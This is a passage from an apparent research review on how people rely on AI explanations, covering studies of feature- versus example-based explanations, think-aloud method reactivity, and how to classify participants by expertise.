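Some participants overrode the model because they had a strong opinion of their own about the answer. One saw that a person drove a truck, believed that private haulage pays well, and decided to ignore the model's prediction. Others used what they knew about the inputs to find fault with the explanation. One noticed that the model had picked out the word "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not really a professor. Participants also overrode the model when it seemed unreliable on similar cases, most often because it had been wrong about both of the similar people shown on the screen. These reasons overlap, and it isn't possible to tell from the recordings how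 much each contributed to a decision.

Participants sometimes overrode the model wrongly. In six decisions with feature-based explanations, the participant's first answer and the model's were both right, but the participant then switched to a wrong one. They mostly did so because they disagreed with a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. No participant made this kind of switch with example-based explanations.

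| Correct decisions | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model, on test data | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| Model, on the cases shown | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People without the AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with example-based explanations | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With example-based explanations, people did better than they had alone and better than the model on the same cases. With feature-based explanations, they did about as well as the model. The next table splits the decisions by which was right at first, the person working alone or the model, and gives the number of correct final decisions in each group.

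| Right at first | Income, feature-based | Income, example-based | Biographies, feature-based | Biographies, example-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model | 44 of 48 | 47 of 47 | 45 of 47 | 41 of 41 |
| Model only | 12 of 17 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |
| Person only | 6 of 14 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 25 | 6 of 21 | 2 of 22 | 4 of 19 |

The example-based explanations helped most where the model was wrong. For incomes, the most striking result is in the last row, where the person and the model were both wrong. There were only two possible answers, so both had given the same one, and the AI's answer reinforced the person's mistake. People corrected the mistake in 1 of 25 decisions with feature-based explanations and in 6 of 21 with example-based ones. When only the model had been right, example-based explanations had no advantage, and for biographies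 people did somewhat worse with them.

The recordings help explain why people gave up correct answers. With feature-based explanations, participants in the income task switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one eight times. In five of these decisions, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they found the explanation agreeable but had looked at only some of the features. In the biography task, participants made this switch ten times. In four of those decisions, the participant disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words were meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway.

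The example-based explanations gave a much clearer warning that the model might be wrong. In the published counts, people made 78 decisions with these explanations when the model was wrong. In 23 of them, the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, and people got 20 right. They got only 14 of the other 55 right. When the model's prediction was correct, it had never been wrong about both similar cases.

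This warning was so reliable that people hardly needed to reason about the cases. In the income task, someone who followed the model except when it had been wrong about both similar people would have made 78 of 104 decisions (75%) correctly, better than the participants did. The participants' talk suggests that they did more than apply a rule. They compared the cases, and some learned from them which details mattered. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether people compared the cases carefully or just noticed two wrong predictions.

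Participants' preferences did not predict which explanations helped them. Eleven participants preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred example-based ones and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature-based explanations made better decisions with example-based ones.

### Three changes at once

Chen and colleagues use participants' first round of decisions as a "No AI" baseline and conclude that feature-based explanations increased overreliance. But the second round differed from the first in three ways: participants saw the AI's predictions and explanations, they thought aloud, and they had already seen every case.

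Any of these could alter a decision. Talking may make people more careful. A second look may reveal something they missed, and people who answer a hard question twice don't always give the same answer, even with no new information. The researchers acknowledge that both talking and repetition may have affected the results. They asked people to talk only in the second round, to save time and avoid tiring them. That is understandable in a 45-minute session, but it left the study without a clean baseline.

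Even if the talk and the repetition made no difference, comparing the results with the baseline can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because everyone who saw a prediction also saw an explanation. On the cases that the model got wrong, people with feature-based explanations went from 31 correct answers out of 78 to 16, but the wrong predictions alone may have caused this drop. Marusich and colleagues' experiment included a group that saw only predictions, so it is better evidence that adding an explanation makes people follow a model more.

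It would have helped if participants had also repeated a few cases without the AI while thinking aloud, and a few others with a prediction but no explanation. The first set would have shown the effects of thinking aloud and repetition, and the second would have separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues separated the prediction from the explanation by revealing them in stages. Each of their 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles, answering first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written justification or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that influenced the AI. Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the prediction and 48.8% with the explanation added. If the researchers had compared only the first and last figures, they would have credited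 the explanation with a gain of nearly 12 points that came entirely from the prediction. Confidence hardly changed when the prediction appeared (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. Because the explanation always came last, this rise may have come from either the explanation or another chance to think.

Chen and colleagues' comparison between the two types of explanation avoids the problem of the three changes, because the same people used both types, in random order, and with each type they thought aloud and were seeing the cases for the second time. With feature-based explanations, people made one more correct decision out of 104 for incomes and three more for biographies than in their first answers to the same cases. With example-based explanations, they made nine more for incomes and 13 more for biographies.

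This is the study's best evidence that the example-based explanations helped more. However, the researchers' statistical tests compare each type of explanation with the first round, not with each other, and each task had only 13 people. The examples also showed the true answers and the model's mistakes, so the result doesn't establish that examples in general are better than scores. Chen and colleagues note that Wang and Yin found no such advantage when they used only examples that the model had predicted correctly.

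The finding that people with example-based explanations outperformed the model also depends on how many of the model's mistakes the researchers included. If the model had been wrong only as often as on test data, and people had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, people with example-based explanations would have been right about 80.7% of the time on incomes, against 80.8% for the model alone, and 75.8% on biographies, against 75.4%. People with feature-based explanations would have been right about 73% of the time on both tasks. This calculation is rough, since people would probably trust a more accurate model more, but it suggests that examples would still have been the better display and that people using them would only have matched the model. Including extra mistakes is a good way to observe how people handle them, but it makes overall accuracy in the study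 a poor predictor of accuracy at work.

### Feature-based explanations since 2023

Later experiments have mostly found that feature-based explanations do little to improve accuracy. Cau and Spano assigned 288 people to one of six versions of their loan task. The estimated effect of SHAP scores on decisions was positive, but it missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) showed 236 people an AI's predictions and had them estimate house prices. People who also saw feature scores made slightly smaller errors than those without an explanation, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They were no more willing to let the AI decide for them.

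Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight ways of calculating SHAP-style scores. Their 37 participants, who included the fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly made people more confident in their decisions. Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern with their puzzles.

A small benefit would be hard to detect in experiments of this size, and the results of two of them tended in that direction. A large benefit looks unlikely, at least for decisions based on tables of data. The evidence on explanations in general is more mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people follow an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which they reduced overreliance.

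Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave Chen and colleagues' tasks to language models instead of people, using reconstructed cases because the originals were no longer available. Each of 14 models judged incomes with no AI, with a prediction and LIME scores, and with a prediction and two similar people as examples. Four of the models produced the same ranking as the human participants, with example-based explanations first, no AI second and feature-based explanations last. But only half a percentage point separates second place from last in the human data, so a model that swaps them has not clearly failed. On the biographies, the models did so well alone that explanations could add little. Language models may be useful for trying out materials cheaply before a pilot, but they can't show whether people will get tired or recognise a repeated case.

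Some explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with an AI's predictions, which were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the predictions answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 answered 72.5% correctly. People with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those without. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

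This may be because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, much as Chen and colleagues' participants could check the model's predictions against the true answers for similar people. With a feature score, readers can only check whether it matches their own opinion. Listening to people as they work through the LSAT questions would show whether they do check the argument, and what they do when they find a flaw.

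## Getting people to think aloud without changing what they do

Listening to people answer LSAT questions shows how they normally check an AI's arguments only if they would have checked them the same way in silence. Having to talk may change what people do, by making them more careful or by distracting them, and researchers call this reactivity. What people say may also leave out part of their thinking or misdescribe it. Researchers call the completeness and accuracy of a verbal report its veridicality. Psychologists have debated both problems for decades, and the most useful advice from that debate is to ask people to say what they are thinking without asking them to explain it.

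### What people can put into words

The usual justification for the think-aloud method comes from *Verbal Reports as Data*, by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), who later expanded their account into a book, *Protocol Analysis* (revised in 1993). They pointed out that researchers who treat talk as data need a theory of how people come to say what they say, just as physicists who weigh things need at least a basic theory of how a balance works.

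Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. People can say whatever is there. While multiplying 17 by 45 in their head, for example, they can mention the 3 to carry and the intermediate result 315 as each comes up. But they have no steps to report when adding 3 and 4, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. When attention moves on, the earlier contents of short-term memory can disappear within seconds, and people can later recall only the part that reached long-term memory.

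With enough practice, people can make more complicated judgments as automatically as they add 3 and 4. A trainee loan officer may go through debt, income and missed payments one at a time, while an officer with 20 years' experience looks at the file and knows to refuse the loan. The experienced officer may therefore have little to say about the judgments they are best at.

Ericsson and Simon divide verbal reports into three levels by how much extra thinking people must do to speak. Suppose an officer is reading the feature-based explanation of the loan application, and it gives debt the highest score.

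At Level 1, the officer says something that is already in their mind as words or numbers, such as "Two missed payments, plus twelve." At Level 2, the officer has a thought that isn't yet in words and has to put it into words. If the screen shows the scores as bars, the officer may see that one is much longer than the rest and say, "Debt's way bigger than the others." At Level 3, the officer has to come up with something new to say. For example, the officer glances at the 46% and is about to refuse when the researcher asks, "Why do you trust this?" The officer looks back at the scores and answers, "Because debt is what usually gets people into trouble, and it's put that at the top."

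According to the theory, Level 1 reports neither slow people down nor change how they think. Level 2 reports may slow people down and leave things out, but the course of their thinking should stay much the same. Level 3 reports can change it, because people attend to information they would otherwise have ignored. Asking people to report only one kind of thought also produces Level 3 reports. For example, an officer told to "say whenever you use the explanation" has to keep checking whether they are using it.

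The level depends on what the person would have been thinking anyway, so you can't determine it from the words alone. "Debt's too high, so no" contains a reason, but an officer who was already thinking that does no extra work to say it. Ericsson and Simon expect a request for reasons to have little effect on someone who would have had them in mind anyway. If the bank makes its officers write a justification for every refusal, a "why" question will probably disturb them less than it would disturb people who only click "approve" or "refuse".

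### A script for the session

The researcher can read out something like this:

> As you decide on these applications, please say whatever you're thinking, as if you were alone and talking to yourself. You don't need to explain it to me or put it in full sentences. Use the screen as you would at work, and take as long as you like. If talking gets in the way of a decision, put the decision first. If you go quiet for a while, I'll remind you to keep talking.

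The script doesn't mention the explanation, because that would tell participants what the study is about. The line about putting the decision first follows a ranking of problems by Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) in *The validity of verbal protocols*. In their view, slower work usually does little harm to a study, gaps in the talk do more, and a change in how people do the task is unacceptable.

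Participants then need to practise. Multiplying 17 by 45 is a good warm-up because the researcher knows roughly what to expect, such as "seven fives are thirty-five, carry three". A second exercise should resemble the real task but leave out the AI, such as choosing between two flats from a table of rents, sizes and travel times. If a participant starts to lecture ("I always look at the rent first, because..."), the researcher can say, "Just tell me what you're thinking; there's no need to explain it." Russo and colleagues gave participants a whole training session on a number puzzle, and afterwards had to prompt them only about once every 50 problems. Some studies use reading a sentence aloud as practice, which gets people used to the microphone but not to voicing their thoughts.

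During the cases, the only prompt should be "Please keep talking", after a fixed period of silence, perhaps 15 seconds. People tend to go quiet when the work is hardest, which is also when an interruption does the most damage. Russo and colleagues prefer good training and few prompts. The table lists some questions to avoid during the cases.

| Question | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|
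| "Why do you trust this?" | Accept that they trust it, then find a reason |
| "Did you notice the score for debt?" | Look at the score, or say they already had |
| "What do you think of the explanation?" | Judge something they might have ignored |
| "What would you have done without the AI?" | Imagine a decision they never made |
| "How do you usually decide these?" | Describe a general method, which may not be the one they just used |

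Prompts that seem harmless can cause the same problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the prompt "What was your first impression when you saw this screen?", which asks a silent participant to stop working and assess the screen.

Researchers can ask about reasons once the last case is over, when the answers can no longer affect a decision. They do best to begin with an open request, such as "Tell me everything you remember thinking about this one", and leave specific questions until later. A participant who mentions unprompted that the applicant's car loan ends next month gives good evidence of having thought about it. The evidence is weaker if they mention it only when asked whether they used anything that wasn't in the model. A yes to "Did you think about the car loan?" is weaker still, because people can say yes without remembering anything.

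Even a careful script won't keep people entirely to Levels 1 and 2. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) reviewed research in which people thought aloud about websites, games and other software. In four studies that tried to prevent explaining, explanations and descriptions of problems still made up 14% to 34% of what people said as they worked. Participants know that somebody wants to learn about the product, so they try to help. People in a study of AI explanations will probably do the same.

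### Does talking change the result?

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy. The correlation was −.03, so whether people talked or kept silent accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in how well they did. But describing or explaining their thoughts made people more accurate. Both kinds of talk made tasks take longer. This pattern is what the theory predicts, though one of the reviewers was also an author of the theory.

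An average effect close to zero can include large effects in opposite directions, as Russo and colleagues found. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: anagrams, mental addition of three three-digit numbers, visual puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes, and choices between two gambles. For the gambles, students had to pick the one that would pay more on average, which meant multiplying in their heads. A typical choice was between a 32% chance of winning $6.90 and a 54% chance of winning $4.30, where the second is better by about 11 cents. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the addition by 14 points. It made no significant difference to accuracy on the anagrams or the visual puzzles.

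These results partly fit the theory of Ericsson and Simon, who had warned that talking might interfere when people have to keep partial results in mind, as in mental addition. But the gambles should have been safe, because they consisted of numbers that are easy to say aloud. The visual puzzles looked riskier, because people had to turn shapes into words, yet they were the only task where thinking aloud significantly changed neither accuracy nor speed. Each student did each task in only one condition, so each result compares two groups of six people, and the exact sizes of the effects are not very reliable. Still, Russo and colleagues were right to conclude that researchers can't yet tell from theory alone which tasks are safe.

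Russo and colleagues speculate that people did better on the gambles when thinking aloud because they preferred to be thorough with someone listening. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs is tedious, and people working in silence may take shortcuts. Checking an AI's explanation is tedious too, so people who would skip it alone might do it in front of a researcher.

Thinking aloud can also make a display harder to understand. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, had 60 psychology students interpret six line graphs, each showing how two variables together affected a third, such as how nitrogen and planting density affected maize yield. The 15 students who studied each graph in silence before saying what it showed interpreted more graphs correctly than the 15 who thought aloud from the start. Two other groups also thought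 aloud, one with no researcher in the room and the other giving a summary afterwards, as the silent group had. Neither did much better than the ordinary think-aloud group, so talking while studying the graphs probably made them harder to interpret.

A chart of SHAP scores is also a graph that many people have to work to understand. If a loan officer misreads the +17 for debt while thinking aloud, talking may have contributed to the mistake. The mistake is still worth knowing about, but researchers shouldn't assume that it is equally common when people read the chart silently.

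In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) tested whether thinking aloud changes how people answer questions that have a tempting wrong answer. The tempting answer is a little like a wrong prediction from an AI. One question asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. Many people say first, but the answer is second. The researchers randomly assigned 99 people on a university campus to think aloud or work silently through ten such questions. Both groups sat at the researchers' table with somebody nearby. The groups did not detectably differ in how many tempting answers they gave or how many questions they got right.

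This is encouraging, but groups of about 50 are often too small to reveal a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. Both groups also had to say after every question whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which may have put the silent group on guard and so made the two groups more alike.

Thinking aloud helped people with gambles, hindered them with graphs and made no visible difference on trick questions. Using an AI's explanation can involve the kinds of work found in all three tasks: tedious checking, reading a chart and resisting an answer that looks right. The average from 94 studies is a good reason to use the method, but a research team can't use it to predict what will happen with its own task.

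### What happens when people have to give reasons

The evidence that people act differently when they have to explain themselves is more consistent. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another. People whom Gagné and Smith asked to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions than others and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who gave their reasons silently improved just as much as those who spoke, so it was finding a reason that helped them.

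An unpublished study by Baranowski, which Ericsson and Simon also describe, used a task closer to a loan officer's work. Psychologists judged a series of clinical profiles twice. The second time, some of them had to talk, and the researcher asked questions whenever a profile seemed to need more explanation. Those who talked took two or three times as long as they had in silence. Their judgments on the two occasions also fitted a single formula less well than those of psychologists who worked in silence both times. This suggests that the questions changed how much weight they gave to different facts in the profile. If loan officers reacted the same way, the questions would partly create the way of deciding that the researcher recorded.

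Asking people for reasons doesn't always change what they do. Brehmer had people predict a number from the length of a line and describe their rule each time, and could detect no change in their predictions. Ericsson and Simon suppose that these people would have worked out a rule consciously anyway. That is plausible, but their theory can explain either result afterwards, by assuming that people already had their reasons in mind if their behaviour stays the same and didn't if it changes. The only way to find out whether asking for reasons changes behaviour on a particular task is to compare with a group that does it silently.

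### Do people know what they were thinking?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known attack on verbal reports, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, they pick a cause that sounds likely, and they are right when the real cause is obvious.

In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The fake heartbeat sped up at slides announcing an electric shock but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats. Yet when the researchers asked how frightened of snakes they were, they didn't report being less afraid. In another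 experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, and their opinion shifted towards the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and seemed unaware that it had changed.

A loan officer might accept a prediction because it is late on a Friday. If asked why, the officer will probably say that the applicant's debt was high. An officer who had never looked at the explanation could give the same reason.

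Ericsson and Simon replied that in most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed, researchers asked for things that people could not have remembered. Some asked long after the event. Others asked what people would have done in different circumstances, or, in effect, why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met. In one study, the researcher said, "I noticed that you took more shock than average", and asked why the participant thought that was. People can answer such questions without consulting their memory. But Ericsson and Simon could not show what those participants had been thinking, because nobody had recorded it at the time.

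The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. Think-aloud sessions collect these kinds of reports. There is also evidence that such reports match behaviour. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule before placing each card and broke it only 11 times over 34,408 cards.

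Sorting cards is much simpler than judging a loan, and what people report can be accurate but still omit something important. If a red bar makes loan officers more likely to refuse than a blue one, they might not mention colour once in a dozen recordings. To detect the effect, researchers would have to change the colour and compare the decisions. What people say aloud is good evidence of what they noticed and considered, but not necessarily of what caused their decisions.

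### During the task or afterwards

Retrospective reports seem to avoid reactivity, because people work in silence and talk later. Hertzum reviewed 42 comparisons of this method with thinking aloud during the task. They came from 29 articles on usability tests, in which researchers look for a product's faults by watching people try it out.

| | Talking during the task, compared with afterwards |
|---|---|
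| Tasks completed successfully | About the same |
| Time on the tasks | Longer, by 0.43 of a standard deviation |
| Length of the whole session | Probably shorter |
| Usability problems found | About the same number |
| What people talk about | Probably more about what they are doing, and less about reasons, problems and improvements |

The similar success rates are reassuring, since the retrospective groups did their tasks silently. But success on a website usually means finding the right page, which people can do through a careful search or a lucky click, so success rates might not reflect a change in how people got there. The difference in what people talk about is also uncertain, because it comes from only a few studies with widely varying results.

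Retrospective reports are limited by memory. Russo and colleagues had some students report their thoughts straight after each problem with only their own answer in front of them. They made 4.6 statements about each visual puzzle, while students who talked as they worked made 17.7. Students who were shown the original problem again said more, but they may not have remembered more. On the addition problems, they made 13.3 statements each, compared with 10.1 from students who talked as they worked. Some of them were probably doing the sum again. Similarly, a loan officer who sees an old application again could make a new decision and describe that instead of the original one.

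A recording of the screen, perhaps with the person's eye movements marked on it, is a safer reminder because it shows what the person did. Eye movements also provide a check on what people say. In a study by Guan and colleagues that Hertzum describes, 88% of the parts of the screen that people mentioned afterwards matched what they had looked at, and only 3% were parts they had never looked at. The remaining 9% didn't fit the order in which they had looked at things. This is a good result for retrospective reports, but the comparison covers only where people looked, and someone can look at the score for debt and later misremember what they thought of it.

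When a session has many cases, it matters when people report. People who report after every case know they will have to explain the next one, and may prepare for that. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, retrospective reports changed accuracy on some tasks too. Hertzum describes a study by Willis and McDonald in which people who reported after each task worked more slowly and made more mistakes than people who reported once at the end. But a loan officer who reports only after 16 applications will have trouble remembering what was special about the third.

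Talking during the task is the better choice for most studies of explanations, because researchers want to know what people notice when they see the prediction. Reporting afterwards suits tasks that talking would disrupt, such as a conversation with a patient or a decision that takes only a few seconds, but it can be hard on participants. In one study of frail, elderly people using an email program, the researchers stopped three of five retrospective sessions because the participants found it stressful to watch their own mistakes.

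### Asking "Why do you trust this?"

Researchers want to know why people trust AI explanations, but asking them during the task is a Level 3 request on Ericsson and Simon's account. An officer who would have accepted the 46% without reading further now has to find a reason, and the explanation is the obvious place to look. The officer may then notice that the model does not account for the car loan that ends next month, and change the decision. People who skip explanations, as many of Spillner and colleagues' participants seem to have done, would probably read more and catch more of the AI's mistakes if they had to justify each answer to a researcher. The session would then understate how much people over-rely on the AI.

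The effect could also go the other way. A feature-based explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. An officer who needs a reason can read one off the screen, and may be less willing to change their mind after saying it aloud. Fox, Ericsson and Best found that explaining makes people more accurate, which favours the more optimistic prediction, but in most puzzles the wrong answer doesn't come with an argument for it.

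For now, the claim that "why" questions hide overreliance rests on evidence from other tasks, because none of the experiments above tested it with an AI's advice. The think-aloud sessions by Buçinca and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues can't settle it either, because neither team had a comparable group that used the AI silently. Chen and colleagues' participants did follow many of the AI's wrong predictions, so thinking aloud doesn't eliminate overreliance.

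A direct test would need to assign people at random to three groups. One would work in silence, one would think aloud with only the neutral prompt, and one would think aloud and also answer "Why do you trust this?" before each final decision. Each person would work in the same room, with the same researcher present, and see the same cases, including a known number of wrong predictions. As in Byrd and colleagues' study, people in the silent group should have someone with them, or the test would confuse the effect of talking with the effect of having someone there. Unlike in that study, they should not be asked questions between cases.

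The main result would be how often each group followed the AI when it was wrong, but the researchers should also count how often each group followed it when it was right. If talking only made people suspicious, they would reject right and wrong predictions alike, whereas people who were checking the predictions would mostly reject the wrong ones. An eye tracker could show whether the talking groups spent longer on the explanation. Hiding the explanation behind a button would be cheaper, but would give everyone an extra step.

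Such a test takes many more people than a think-aloud study. Suppose each person sees six wrong predictions, the silent group follows about half of them, and people's real tendencies to follow the AI vary about as much as their scores would vary by chance alone. The researchers would then need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points, or about 33 per group for a drop of 20 points. The silent group takes the least work, since there is nothing to transcribe or code. Recording the others is feasible too, as Wurgaft and colleagues showed in a large online study.

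A team with only a dozen specialists can roughly check whether thinking aloud changes what they do by having each specialist do half the cases silently and half aloud, with the order reversed for half the group. This works only if the effects of talking don't carry over into the silent cases. In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon describe, people who had thought aloud through 15 problems did about as well on five silent ones as people who had been silent throughout. But the effects of giving reasons can carry over. People who had to justify their moves in the Tower of Hanoi still did better on a later puzzle. A team that wants to ask its specialists "why" should wait until they have finished every case, including the silent ones.

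## Choosing participants by expertise

A study of how people use explanations of a bank's lending model could describe either a loan officer or the data scientist who built the model as an expert, but the two would probably use the same explanation in different ways. A loan officer with 20 years' experience may never have seen a SHAP chart. The data scientist can read the chart but may not know whether nine years in one job makes an applicant a safer risk.

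Studies of explanations often treat three kinds of expertise as one, though a person can have any of them without the others. Expertise in the subject of the decision, here lending, lets a loan officer see that two missed payments during a strike matter less than two missed payments last month. Expertise in machine learning lets someone suspect that a model has learned too much from a few odd cases. Expertise with the explanation tool keeps someone from misreading the +17 for debt.

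Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue against placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate formal knowledge from courses and textbooks, instrumental knowledge (skill with tools), and personal knowledge from experience. A person can have each kind of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, which makes nine combinations. That is too many to recruit for, but the scheme is useful for describing who took part. It also allows for knowledge that carries over from one area to another. Suresh and colleagues mention clinicians who wanted an introduction to AI but already understood from other clinical technology that its output would not be perfect.

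Some evidence suggests that the distinction between kinds of experience matters. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, had 119 machine-learning practitioners answer questions about a dataset and a model, and asked them separately about their experience with machine learning, explanation tools in general, and the study's set-up. People who had spent more hours using explanation tools were less likely to choose answers that looked right on a chart but were wrong. Months of practice in machine learning did not predict this. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, but a single score for "experience" might have hidden it.

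### Crossing birds with AI

If everyone in a study who knows a lot about the subject also knows a lot about AI, the researchers can't tell which kind of knowledge accounts for what they observe. They can avoid this by recruiting participants with each combination of subject and AI expertise levels.

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, did this with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They interviewed each user for about an hour and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation the app might offer. The grid shows the number of participants in each cell.

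| | Little knowledge of AI | Some knowledge of AI | Uses, studies or works with AI daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of birds | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Some knowledge of birds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Much knowledge of birds | 2 | 3 | 2 |

To recruit participants, Kim and colleagues posted a screening survey on Twitter, in an online birding community, in a group for people who use AI in conservation, and in their own university's chat workspaces, then chose among the people who replied. A random sample of the app's users would probably have included very few ornithologists who also build AI systems, so it made sense to look for them in a conservation AI group.

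The levels were described in terms that people could recognise themselves in. Someone with little knowledge of birds might have "recently started birding", while someone at the middle level had been birding for a few years or could identify most local birds. The lowest level of AI knowledge ranged from knowing nothing to having heard of a few concepts, and two people at this level didn't know that Merlin used AI. The researchers then checked participants' survey answers against what they said in the interview.

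The researchers did not vary experience with the app. All 20 participants were active users, and 19 used it at least once a week. Keeping this experience similar is a practical way to handle a third kind of expertise. A grid of three kinds at three levels each would have 27 cells, and few teams could fill them all, regardless of how many people each cell needs.

The grid helps researchers interpret what participants said. Three participants wanted to use explanations to help the developers improve the app, for example by marking a highlighted region as not part of the bird. All three worked with AI, but one knew little about birds and the other two knew a lot, so their interest in giving feedback seems to be related to their knowledge of AI.

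Readers can also check claims about the groups, because Kim and colleagues listed which participants were in each cell and gave participant numbers with their findings. One of the mock-ups listed features such as "long beak", each with a number showing how much it counted. The researchers report that people with little AI background found the numbers overwhelming, while those with a strong background found all the explanations intuitive. But one of the four people who found this explanation overwhelming worked with AI.

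The grid also left out interest in birds, which mattered. Apart from a few people who worked with AI, the participants most willing to make an effort to learn about the app's AI were three who were exceptionally interested in birds. None of the three was in the group that knew most about birds, and one was in the group that knew least. Researchers can easily confuse enthusiasm with knowledge when recruiting, because enthusiasts are also the people who answer surveys.

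### Deciding who counts as an expert

Some researchers don't report how they sorted participants by expertise. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten machine-learning novices with ten experts and found that the novices tended to rate explanations more favourably. But the main text gives no criterion for calling someone an expert, so readers can't tell whether the experts were professionals with a decade of practice or students who had taken a course.

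Recruiters can judge expertise by job title, years of experience, self-ratings, an objective test or a screening interview. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, collected all five in a study of how expert and novice data scientists use SHAP. Their first attempt at recruitment failed.

Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on LinkedIn and on Reddit forums about machine learning. People who responded took an AI literacy test that other researchers had already validated, with 31 multiple-choice questions on topics such as recognising AI, ethics and data. About 400 people got high scores. When the interviews began, however, the researchers found that most of these participants lacked the knowledge their scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers don't report how many of the 400 they interviewed or how people had got their scores,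 but people can paste multiple-choice questions into a chatbot, even when the test has been validated. The team had also asked people to rate their own AI literacy in a questionnaire, but almost everyone rated themselves highly, so the ratings didn't help to tell them apart.

Naqvi and colleagues discarded this round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry Slack channels, LinkedIn groups and referrals from people they trusted. This time they received 290 responses, from which 108 people qualified and 23 completed the study, 12 experts and 11 novices. The researchers classed people who scored 33% to 66% as novices and those who scored 67% or more as experts. They chose these cut-offs after looking at the distribution of scores, so that the groups would differ meaningfully in performance and be similar in size. Choosing cut-offs this way is convenient, but it makes "expert"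 depend on who happened to answer the survey.

Before the task, the researchers also interviewed participants about their experience and how they usually worked. If the interview and the score disagreed, they relied on the interview. Their table of participants shows how often the measures disagreed.

| Measure | What it can tell a recruiter | What it showed about the 23 participants |
|---|---|---|
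| Job title | Roughly what people do all day | Both groups included AI researchers and teaching assistants |
| Time in the job | How much practice they may have had | Three novices had more than nine of the 12 experts |
| Self-rating | How knowledgeable they feel | All 12 experts rated their machine-learning knowledge 5 or 6 out of 7, but so did six novices |
| Objective test | What they can answer, alone or with help | Seven of the 11 novices scored above the expert cut-off, and one expert scored 45% |
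| Screening interview | How they describe their own work | It overruled the test for eight people |

Naqvi and colleagues describe these changes as rare, but eight of 23 participants is over a third. Using the scores alone would have given them 18 experts and five novices. One of their novices, an engineer with 40 months in the job, tied for the highest score in the study.

The interviewers may well have been right, since someone can know a lot about AI ethics and how to recognise AI without being good at exploring a dataset. But the groups depend on the interviewers' judgement, which another team would have trouble reproducing from the published description. It would help to write down beforehand what an expert's answer should contain, and to have two people judge each interview without seeing the test score. Interviewers should ask about particular events, such as the last time a model's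 output surprised the person and how they found out why. For loan officers, the number of applications they decided last year would be more informative than their job title.

### Impostors and hidden chatbots

People also lie to get into studies outside AI research. *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* (Gray, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 23 studies whose researchers had tried to detect impostors. Researchers in 18 of the studies found them, and they made up between 3% and 94% of participants, depending on the study. The review covered only researchers who were looking for impostors, so it can't show how common they are in general.

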